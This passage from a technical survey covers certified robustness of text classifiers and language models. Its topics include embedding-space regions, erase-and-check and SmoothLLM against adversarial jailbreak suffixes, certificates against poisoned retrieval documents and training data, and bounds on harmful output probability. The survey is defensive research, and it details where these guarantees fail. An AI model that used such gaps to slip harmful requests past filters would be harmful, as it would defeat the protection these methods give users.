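| Box around altered versions of each question | 1.80 / 47.67 | 50.09 / 28.74 |

*Regions with a proof / altered questions inside a region, in per cent, from Casadio and colleagues.*

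The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost nothing except the original questions. For the medical data, they contained 10 of 11,209 altered versions. The classifier reads 30 numbers per question, so making a cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by 10³⁰. The wider cubes contain many more sentences, but the verifier could verify few or none of these cubes. If a paper reported only the share of cubes verified, the small cubes would look like the best choice.

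### Regions built from rewordings

The boxes in the last row are meant to improve this trade-off. For each question, Casadio and colleagues generate several altered versions and embed them all. They rotate the axes to match the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then draw the smallest box along those axes that contains the embeddings. The rotation leaves less empty space in the box. A convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, would leave even less, but computing it in 30 dimensions takes too much computation.

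The boxes for the chatbot questions were built from word-level edits. They have about the same average volume as the wider cubes but contain more of the altered questions. The boxes for the medical questions were built from rewordings by a program called Polyjuice. They are about 200 times larger than the wider cubes on average, yet ERAN proved ten times as many of them, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size.

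Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 11.69% of the chatbot boxes and 61.57% of the medical ones. Adversarial training on the same boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

The 47.67% in the table includes boxes without a proof, so it is not the share of altered questions that a certificate covers. The same kinds of program produced the altered questions and the boxes, so these questions may be easier to capture than questions written by people.

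In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues built boxes from typos, word edits and Vicuna's rewordings, and counted only the boxes with a proof. At best, these contained 21.65% of the altered chatbot questions and 70.6% of the medical ones. However, there were as many test sentences as altered questions generated to build the boxes, so they appear to be the same sentences. A box contains the sentences used to build it, which would explain why these figures are so close to the shares of boxes with a proof, 21.89% and 73.47%. The results are therefore weak evidence about new wordings.

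Part of the improvement came from a filter that discards a rewording if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is 0.6 or less. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For the chatbot questions, the filter raised the share of boxes with a proof from 15.92% to 21.89%. But it relies on the same embedding model whose similarity scores are in doubt. The filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of the chatbot questions when it used the smallest of three embedding models, and 82% when it used the largest.

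### Measuring embedding errors

A region has an embedding error if it contains a sentence from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues looked for such errors by embedding altered versions of the negative sentences and checking whether any fell inside a region for the positive class. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 chatbot regions (0.09%) had an embedding error. One of the sentences responsible was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?". None of the 989 medical regions had an embedding error.

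The count varies with the classifier even when the regions stay the same, so it seems to include only regions with a proof. About 744 chatbot regions had a proof, which would make their error rate about 0.4%. This rate is a lower limit, because a region may contain wrong sentences that nobody tested.

The measure also leaves out rewordings of positive questions that no longer fit their label. The regions include these rewordings because the boxes are drawn around them. If one in five of Vicuna's rewordings has the wrong label, as the annotators' judgements suggest for the chatbot questions, and the errors are independent, about 67% of boxes built with five rewordings contain at least one wrongly labelled rewording. The similarity filter may remove some of these, but Casadio and colleagues could not check directly whether it removes the right ones.

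The harm a wrong sentence can do depends on what the region certifies. Casadio and colleagues propose placing the classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter. A wrong sentence in a region for disclosure questions then causes an unnecessary disclosure, a minor nuisance. If the region certified requests as safe, a wrong sentence could be a dangerous request that the filter is guaranteed to let through.

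### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that robustness should not mean an unchanged answer in the first place. When someone negates a review, a good classifier should change its label. Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule that turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts, each with its own right answer. With p as the model's performance on the task and p′ as its performance on texts from S′, the model is semantically robust if

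average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. In the definition, an ideal oracle knows the right answer for every text and rejects texts that don't belong to the task, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. In practice, the researchers used templates with known labels. "This @CATEGORY@ movie is not @AUGMENT@ @NEGATIVE@", for example, produces positive reviews such as "This horror movie is not very bad".

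La Malfa and Kwiatkowska claim that semantic robustness provides stronger guarantees than the usual definition. It covers more kinds of language, but it is an average measured on samples, not a proof. Its condition requires every generated text to be right only if p is 1 and τ is 0.

The experiment used 20 small networks of each of four designs, all trained on SST. Each design averaged about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On the templates, average accuracy was 40–48% for negation, 47–55% for reviews that mix praise and criticism, and 47–56% for sarcasm. With two labels, guessing would score about 50%.

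Next they trained two of the designs with interval bounds, so that small shifts in the embeddings would not change the label. This lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy on mixed reviews from 47% to 28–29% and had little effect on negation. It raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negation from 38% to 47–50%, but their sarcasm results varied too much to interpret.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that networks robust in the usual sense are still linguistically brittle. Their experiment supports this for robustness to small movements in embedding space, but it didn't test networks certified against synonyms. Each coordinate could move by at most 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, so the permitted movements may not have reached any other word. Ordinary networks did about as badly, so the results also don't show that certified training causes these failures.

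Adding examples of the three phenomena to the training data raised the recurrent networks' accuracy on negation from 48% to 64% but lowered their accuracy on sarcasm from 56% to 48%. The fully connected and convolutional networks did not improve significantly on any of them.

BERT, with no robustness training, did much better. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was also 90%, but it scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed reviews and about 84.5% on sarcasm. The researchers attribute this mainly to its pretraining on large amounts of text. If they are right, larger pretrained models may handle these phenomena better still, though higher measured accuracy would not be a guarantee.

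### The case for narrow certificates

Jia and colleagues accept that their certificates cover only a small part of language. They call robustness to word substitutions "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. One ordinary network classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Tests on sarcasm or negation would not reveal this mistake, but a certificate for the review guarantees that no combination of permitted substitutes causes such an error.

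Certified training also nearly eliminated errors that took the attack more than a couple of substitutions to cause. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the network had been unsure before any words were changed. It had given the right label a probability above 70% in only 14% of them, compared with 92% of the errors under ordinary training and 87% under data augmentation.

This defence assumes that the substitutes preserve the right answer. Where they don't, an unchanged label is a mistake, and the certificate guarantees it.

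A certificate can also prove properties other than an unchanged label. Casadio and colleagues describe work from 2020 that verified whether a model avoids becoming more confident when words are removed from its input. Another option is to use a template, a sentence with a list of permitted words in some positions. Interval bounds could cover all versions of "This horror movie is not very bad" at once, with "positive" as the label to prove. With 10 film categories, 10 adverbs and 20 adjectives, there would be 2,000 versions, few enough to run the classifier on each one instead. Either method would give a proof about negation, but only for sentences built on that template.

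## Certificates for large language models against altered prompts and documents

Most certificates so far were developed for small classifiers, and large language models are harder to certify. Many of these models run behind an online service, so only the developer can bound the network's computation. Inputs can be very long, and by the masking formula, certifying a 10,000-word document against 100 replaced words requires a classifier that can recognise the label from 69 visible words. Smoothing needs thousands of calls per text, and each call is slow and costs money. The output is free text, in which many wordings can be equally good, so a proof that the wording never changes would be hard to obtain and of little use.

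Most certificates cover a yes-or-no judgement, usually whether a prompt is harmful. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) list three judgements that could be certified: a detector's verdict on the prompt, whether the response opens with a particular word such as "sure", and a judge's verdict on the whole response. The third is the most general, but they expect useful certificates for it to be difficult and certify only detectors. A certified detector limits which prompts reach the model, but its certificate doesn't cover what the model writes.

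### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 to detect harmful prompts even when someone has added text to them. The method needs a filter, which can be any program that labels prompts harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the prompt as received and on every version with up to d tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

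To prove this, suppose someone adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt. Erasing exactly those tokens restores the original, so the original is among the versions checked. If the filter flags the original as harmful, the method rejects the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. So if the filter catches 95% of a set of harmful prompts, the method catches at least 95% of the same prompts with up to d tokens added.

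The proof involves no sampling, and its only assumption about the filter is that it always gives the same text the same label. The tokenizer must also split the original prompt the same way with and without the addition, since otherwise erasing whole tokens may not restore the prompt.

The cost depends on where the additions may be.

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
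| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt | 811 |
| Up to 3 tokens anywhere in a 30-token prompt | 4,526 |
| Up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 30-token prompt | about 1.05 billion |

The extra checks can make the method reject more harmless prompts, because one mistake is enough for a rejection. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts at each of the 21 lengths, the method rejects between 1% and 21% of them, depending on how often the mistakes coincide. With 4,526 versions, the same error rate could in principle make it reject every harmless prompt. Erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, "How can I kill a person's fear of flying?" can be shortened to "How can I kill a person".

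The guarantee has the same weakness as the synonym certificates in the previous section, because an addition can change the right answer. A parent might paste a threatening message into a chatbot and add "My son received this. Whom should I call?" If the filter flags the message alone and the addition is within the limit, the method is certain to reject the parent's question. The guarantee also doesn't cover a harmful prompt after someone replaces or reorders its words, since erasing tokens doesn't restore the original.

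### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

SmoothLLM, from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), applies smoothing to the model's responses. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A second program classifies each response as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the responses from the majority class, so users still receive free text.

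SmoothLLM's certificate concerns harmful requests that end in an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) restates the central assumption, called k-instability, that the suffix stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. The rest of the proof calculates how often random edits change at least k characters of the suffix.

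If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, then an average of 10 changes fall in the suffix, and the probability of at least 6 is 97.8%. If the suffix is 6-unstable, each copy therefore has at least a 97.8% chance of producing a harmless response, and a majority vote is almost certain to be harmless.

The masking certificate holds for any replacement, whereas this one depends on a property of the attacker's text, which the defender usually doesn't have in advance. Even with the text, nobody could confirm k-instability by testing. The assumption requires every string that differs from the given suffix in at least six places to fail, so a single exception refutes it. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 printable characters, and nearly all of them differ from the suffix by that much.

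Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found exceptions. As the number of changed characters rose, the share of successful attacks declined roughly exponentially instead of dropping to zero. They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition: if at least k characters of the suffix change, the probability of a harmful response is at most ε. With α as the probability that one copy produces a harmless response, this gives

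α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes fall in the suffix),

P(defence succeeds) = P(at least half of N copies are harmless).

For Llama 2 and one type of attack, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 to the attack's success rate after k random changes. The curve first falls below 5% at k = 6. In the 240-character example, α is then at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. They suggest 10 copies for a 95% chance that the defense succeeds, but by their formula 3 copies already give 98.6% and 10 give 99.998%.

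Such high figures depend on treating an average over many prompts as if it held for each one. Suppose 5% of adversarial prompts survive almost any change and the rest survive almost none. The average survival rate is about 5%, but all ten copies of a resistant prompt would produce harmful responses. The defence would then fail for about 5% of prompts, however many copies it used, because voting corrects only failures that vary from copy to copy.

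The fitted curve also starts at about 31% for unchanged prompts, which suggests that most prompts in the sample did not work even before they were changed. Of those that did, about 14% would still work after six changes, compared with 4% of the whole sample.

The new condition can be tested for a known suffix, but not for one that nobody has written yet. If 59 random copies with six or more changes in the known suffix all produce harmless responses, ε is at most 5% with 95% confidence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence, and warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other models and attacks. The result is therefore a forecast for attacks like those in the sample, not a certificate in the sense of a proof that covers a whole perturbation set.

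### The knapsack certificate

Chen and colleagues use a proof that holds for any replaced tokens. They smooth a detector that outputs a score near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for others. The vote p_A is the average score over random copies of the prompt, and the smoothed detector flags the prompt if p_A is at least a threshold τ. The certificate must show that p_A stays at or above τ after someone replaces d tokens.

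The proof considers the worst detector consistent with the measured vote. Each possible random copy has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the altered prompt. The worst detector gives high scores to copies that are likely under the original prompt and unlikely under the altered one. Its vote is p_A for the original prompt and as low as possible for the altered prompt.

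This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with items of different weights and values. Here each copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original and whose value is its probability under the alteration. The task is to reach a total weight of p_A with the lowest total value. If the detector may give fractional scores, one can solve this by taking items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the lowest, until their total weight reaches p_A.

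If the program masks each token with probability β, there are only two kinds of item. Copies that show at least one of the d replaced tokens have a total weight of 1 − β^d and no value, because the altered prompt cannot produce them. All other copies are equally likely under both prompts. The lowest possible vote is therefore

p_A − (1 − β^d),

which agrees with the result for random deletion in the section on smoothing. The program can also replace tokens with random ones instead of masking them. The altered prompt can then produce every copy, so no item is free. For the same vote and noise level, the certificate is at least as strong as with masking, provided that β is not extremely close to 1. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues prove that no method that knows only the vote can give a better bound for detectors with fractional scores.

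The detectors were language models given a system prompt (standing instructions) for judging safety. They were tested on 50 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. Each certificate used a million random copies, had 99% confidence for its individual request, and allowed replacements anywhere in the prompt.

| Model used as detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
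| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

*Average certified radius in tokens, with 10% of tokens changed in each copy, from Chen and colleagues.*

These radii depend on a very low threshold, τ = 0.000046, at which the detector flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With masking, replacing d tokens can lower even a unanimous vote to β^d, so certifying d tokens requires β^d to be at least τ. At β = 0.1, the radius can be at most 4. With τ also at 0.1, certifying even one replaced token requires every possible masked copy to look harmful, which no finite sample can establish. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative set-ups, the average radius fell to zero for both types of noise.

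They chose the threshold by running the detectors on harmless prompts, but note that this does not independently estimate the false-alarm rate. Using such a threshold also takes a lot of computation. If an altered prompt's vote has fallen to exactly 0.000046, a program must draw about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of getting even one that looks harmful.

Chen and colleagues also studied a setting meant for suffixes. They kept the first 10 tokens fixed, added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With 25% of these tokens changed, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. The radius counts tokens replaced within the padded region, not the length of an arbitrary suffix that someone might append.

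More noise gave larger radii in this setting, 11.47 for random replacement at 50% and infinity at 100%. At 100%, the detector in effect classifies only the first 10 tokens, so later tokens cannot change the result. As with erase-and-check, it would therefore keep the label "harmful" even if later words made the request harmless.

### How few words carry the meaning

The radii of about 2 in the table are close to the largest a sensible detector could have, because replacing a single word can change the right answer, as it can with film reviews. For example, "How do I poison my neighbour?" becomes harmless if "thank" replaces "poison".

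Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly can have a radius of at most K − 1. From their own annotation of the 50 requests, they estimate that K − 1 averages 2.12, compared with an average radius of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector. A real detector can exceed the limit for some requests, but it is then certain to raise false alarms.

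Random masking also limits the certified radius. If each token is masked with probability β, a fraction β^K of the copies lose all K essential tokens. A correct detector does not flag those copies as harmful, so its vote is at most 1 − β^K. With K = 2 and 10% masking, the vote is at most 0.99. Certifying against two replaced tokens would require a vote slightly above 0.99, so the radius cannot exceed 1.

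To test longer inputs, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times within one prompt. Five repetitions raised the annotated limit from 2.12 to 14.60. With 25% random replacement, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius rose from 1.06 to 6.62, while the limit imposed by the noise rose from 2.10 to 7.96. Most of the gap to 14.60 therefore comes from the noise rather than from a loose proof. Noise that left the essential words unchanged could help, but the proof would have to account for noise that depends on the text. Repetition is an artificial way to lengthen a prompt, so real long documents may behave differently.

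The knapsack certificates cover replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, so they complement erase-and-check, which covers added tokens but not replaced ones. Neither covers a completely reworded request.

### Certificates for classification and arithmetic

Smoothing also applies when a language model's answer is a short label. *CluCERT*, described in the section on smoothing, applies it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by treating the final number as the label. With GPT-3.5, the average radius was 1.16 words, lower than on SST or AG-News but above RanMASK's 0.80. The standard deviation on GSM8K was larger than the average, so many problems probably had a radius of 0. CluCERT produces its random copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

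Another problem with the CluCERT radii is that they depend on a factor γ, which scales down the attacker's influence on the vote. The theorem defines γ as the highest probability, over all permitted changes, that an affected copy gets a different label. The proof also assumes that the program fills the hidden positions in a fixed way, so for any one change and choice of positions, the label either differs or does not. γ therefore equals 1 if any permitted change alters even one copy's label.

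In practice CluCERT sets γ to the correct label's share of the vote, as RanMASK does with its factor β. The same objection applies: a share of 0.7 reduces the attacker's assumed influence by 30%, and a less certain model gets a larger reduction.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to chatbots by separating the user's text from the fixed template around it. The method hides words only in the user's text and stops the model from attending to them, so the visible words keep their positions. Copies of a prompt can share the computation for the template, which reduces the total computation. The researchers also train the model to judge safety from partial text.

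However, the condition Cheng and colleagues print for the certified radius is too weak. Suppose the replaced words are hidden in 60% of the copies. The printed condition then accepts any label that leads, even with 51% of the vote. But an attacker could affect the other 40% of the copies and reduce that label's share to 11%, so a valid certificate would require a lead of more than 80 points. They also report that their method lowered the success rate of one type of attack on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This measured result does not depend on the condition.

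### Corrupted documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection controls a whole passage, which is far more text than the word-level certificates cover. But a false passage doesn't change the right answer to the user's question, so the chatbot's answer should stay the same, which is not always true when someone edits the prompt itself.

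RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) keeps the passages apart so that each can affect only a limited part of the result. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes two versions. In one, the model answers the question once for each passage, then writes a final answer from the keywords that appear in many of those answers.

Suppose there are 10 passages, and the program keeps keywords that appear in at least 4 of the 10 answers. Replacing one passage changes any keyword's count by at most 1, so it can only add keywords with a count of 3 or remove keywords with a count of 4. If there are three such keywords in total, the attacker can produce at most eight different keyword lists. A verifier can run the model on all eight, and if every final answer is correct, replacing any one passage cannot lead to a wrong answer. This guarantee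 holds only if the model always gives the same answer when it receives the same keywords.

The other version needs access to the next-token distributions. It averages them over the separate passages and picks a token only if its lead over the alternatives exceeds a threshold. With 10 passages, replacing one can change an average probability by at most 0.1 and a lead by at most 0.2, so the method will still pick any token whose lead exceeded the threshold by more than 0.2.

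These proofs work only if several passages independently support the right answer. If only one document contains the answer, or if the answer requires combining facts from two documents, reading each passage separately may not be enough. The proofs also assume that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages, so they would not apply if a search engine returned mostly planted documents.

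### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant examples in the model's training data, which is called poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker certify generated text against poisoning by extending a method for classifiers. They divide the training examples into separate groups, called shards, train one model on each, and choose every output by a vote among the models. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard. If the top choice leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, k changes to the data cannot alter the result.

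Generation complicates this, because each token depends on the tokens before it. Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The number of poisoned examples certified for the whole response is the lowest number certified for any of its tokens.

A response is stable if poisoning cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if poisoning cannot produce a specified harmful output. Validity is usually easier to prove. Suppose 20 models cast 13 votes for one token, 6 for a second and 1 for a third. Four poisoned shards are enough to make the second token win, by 10 votes to 9. A harmful token that starts with no votes needs seven poisoned shards to win, by 7 votes to 6. But validity covers only the specified wording, so a paraphrase of the harmful text needs its own certificate.

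In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned models to choose which of 150 software tools to use for a task. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. The median radius was 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is almost the maximum for 500 votes, so the models were nearly unanimous on at least half of the test cases.

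The radius does not depend on whether the chosen tool was right, and only 67% of the chosen tools were right (40% without fine-tuning). The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in that model's training data could affect every vote.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. They could run in parallel on enough hardware. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster because the models could share the earlier computation, but it also lowered the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

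Results for open-ended responses were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between responses into 20 shards and trained models of one to four billion parameters. The best voting method certified an average of about 8 tokens at the start of a response as stable against one poisoned example. The average was about 1 token against nine poisoned examples, which is the most that 20 votes can cover with the basic rule.

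To test validity, they took a specific unwanted response to each prompt and measured how many tokens into it the certificates reached. The average was 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8 to 9 with nine. In separate tests with actual poisoned data, voting reduced the attacks' highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificates allow for the worst possible effect of each poisoned example, which real attacks may not achieve.

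### Random changes to a prompt

Most typos are accidental. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify answers against random changes, using tasks in which the first generated token determines the answer. Their certificates guarantee that the model still answers correctly on at least 90% of the changed versions of a prompt. As with the 688 random variants, this does not protect against deliberately chosen changes.

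The proof uses the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the best alternative's score. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the average margin over random changes is at least 3.16 standard deviations above zero, at most 10% of the changes can make the margin negative. This requirement is cautious, since fewer than one change in a thousand would make the margin negative if the margins followed a bell curve.

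Zhou and colleagues found that random changes often push a model's scores in a consistent direction, which can reduce the margin. They estimate this shift from altered prompts and subtract a correction from the scores, a step they call debiasing. Debiasing requires access to the model's weights but adds almost no computation per answer.

| Model | Changes to prompt format | Typos and similar changes |
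|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 → 17.4 | 20.7 → 29.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 → 36.4 | 8.8 → 13.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 → 55.7 | 32.4 → 63.8 |

*Average share of examples with a certificate before and after debiasing, in per cent, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Accuracy on altered versions of the certified examples was close to 100%, above the guaranteed 90%. Debiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16% on average, depending on the model and the type of change. The experiments included only tasks on which the model did well with unaltered prompts and worse with altered ones, so the percentages may differ for other tasks.

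A certificate of this kind applies only if users' changes follow the same distribution as those in the proof. A single prompt can also be tested directly, without access to the model's weights. If the model answers 29 random versions of the prompt correctly, then with 95% confidence it answers at least 90% of all versions correctly. The method of Zhou and colleagues has a clearer advantage when it covers new prompts from the same source without testing each one. Its average guarantees for such prompts ranged from 4.6% to 42.8%, after debiasing and under further assumptions about the source.

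## Probability guarantees for generated text

A language model picks its words at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable response on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. This section covers three kinds of guarantee that limit how often the response is unacceptable. Unlike most certificates for altered prompts, they apply to free text.

| Claim | What is random | Example |
|---|---|---|
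| About one prompt | the model's choice of tokens | This prompt gets an acceptable response with probability 0.6 to 0.9. |
| About a source of prompts | which prompts come up | At least 42% of the prompts from this source are risky. |
| About new data (coverage) | which questions come up, in calibration and in use | At least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. |

None of these claims holds for every edited version of a prompt. A prompt may get an acceptable response 99% of the time, while the same prompt with a typo gets one 20% of the time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt in a set to prove a claim about all of them.

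### Bounding the probability for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of an acceptable response without sampling. It needs the model's next-token probabilities and a checker, any program that labels finished responses acceptable or unacceptable and always gives the same text the same label.

BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree, where each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At each step, the program takes the most probable response it has not yet processed. If that response is unfinished, the program runs the model once and adds every possible next token, including the end-of-text marker. If the response is finished, the checker labels it.

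Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Is the museum open on Mondays?", and the right answer is no.

| Step | Response taken | Probability | What happens | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing yet) | 1.00 | model run: "No" 0.70, "Yes" 0.12, other openings 0.18 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No", unfinished | 0.70 | model run: text ends 0.60, text goes on 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "No", finished | 0.60 | checker accepts | 0.6 to 1 |
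| 4 | "Yes", unfinished | 0.12 | model run: text ends 0.10, text goes on 0.02 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 5 | "Yes", finished | 0.10 | checker rejects | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The checker has now accepted responses with a total probability of 0.6 and rejected responses with a total of 0.1, leaving 0.3 unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.6, if all the unresolved responses are unacceptable, and 0.9, if they are all acceptable. Bounds computed this way are correct after every step, so the program can stop at any time.

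BEAVER normally stops when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that explores the tree one model run at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. A partial response is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so every such method must expand every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

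The tolerance applies to each unresolved response separately, not to their total. A thousand unresolved responses, each with probability 0.0003, have a total probability of 0.3, so a small tolerance can still leave a wide gap between the bounds. Real vocabularies contain around 150,000 tokens, and BEAVER follows at most the 500 most probable ones at each step. It counts the rest as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid.

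### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Three tasks tested whether a model would reveal an address from the published emails of the energy company Enron, write code with a known type of security flaw, or continue a text in toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, and each prompt combined a request with a system prompt that pressed the model to comply. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, safe if it is at least 0.9, and open if the bounds allow either.

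| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

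*Risky / safe / open prompts out of 300, from Wadhwa and colleagues.*

Across all five models, 6% of the email prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the coding prompts stayed open. Email addresses are the easiest case because a few short responses have most of the probability. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others, and a response that reached the limit counted as finished. A coding prompt labelled safe is therefore safe only for the first 32 tokens, a few lines of code.

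A smaller tolerance settles more prompts, but the cost rises quickly. The following figures are for Qwen3-4B on the coding task.

| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes more than five times as many runs and narrows the gap by less than 40%. If this trend continued, an average gap of 0.01 would take over 10,000 times as many runs as the last row. Showing that unacceptable responses have a probability below one in a thousand is therefore impractical for most such prompts, even at this length.

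### The comparison with sampling

The paper reports that BEAVER's largest advantage over a sampling-based verifier was for toxicity, where it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts over all five models. For insecure code the ratio was 1.2. For email addresses the two methods found almost the same number of risky prompts, but the sampler needed 13 times as many model runs.

The sampler in this comparison is unusual in that it draws responses, adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, and counts the remaining probability as unresolved. Like BEAVER, it has no statistical error, but a repeated response adds nothing to the total, and a new response of 32 tokens usually adds very little because its probability is tiny.

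Ordinary sampling, which accepts a small error rate, would do much better. If 10 out of 20 sampled responses are toxic, the probability of a toxic response is above 10% with 99.999% confidence. Sampling 20 responses of 32 tokens takes at most 640 model runs, close to BEAVER's average of 538 on this task. If 29 responses in a row are acceptable, the same number as for random changes to a prompt, that would show with 95% confidence that a prompt is safe. This might settle many of the unresolved coding prompts. For clearly risky or clearly safe prompts, BEAVER's advantage is that it avoids sampling error, rather than that it needs less computation.

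### The checker and the sampling settings

A BEAVER certificate is a claim about the checker's labels. For toxicity, the checker was Detoxify, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the score at which a text counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. Each count is correct for its definition of toxicity. If Detoxify misses an insult, the insult counts as acceptable in the certificate.

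The certificate also depends on how the software draws tokens. Most programs let the operator set a temperature, and values below 1 make probable tokens even more probable. These programs can also exclude improbable tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the unmodified probabilities, at temperature 1, and then repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B with other settings.

| Settings | Insecure code | Toxic language |
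|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no tokens excluded | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.7, only the likeliest tokens (at most 20) | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Always the most probable token | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

*Risky / safe / open prompts out of 300, from Wadhwa and colleagues.*

A developer who uses the settings in the second row should verify those settings directly. Direct verification gives a verdict on nearly all the prompts and, for code, takes only about a quarter as many model runs. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its settings, and the certificate for the second-row settings would then no longer apply.

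Between 3 and 6 of the 300 labels changed between runs with identical settings, because the server returned slightly different probabilities. The proof assumes these probabilities are exact. Szász and colleagues exploited the same difference between exact and computed numbers to make verifiers give wrong results.

### Searching only for harmful responses

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explore the same kind of tree but compute only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Their checker also labels partial responses, and they assume that a response with a harmful beginning remains harmful whatever follows. They therefore add a partial response's whole probability to the bound as soon as the checker rejects it.

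To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's internal state with a direction computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample responses. It expands the branches that are both probable and close to that direction. The comparison has no proof behind it, but it only decides where to search, so a poor comparison makes the bound lower without making it false.

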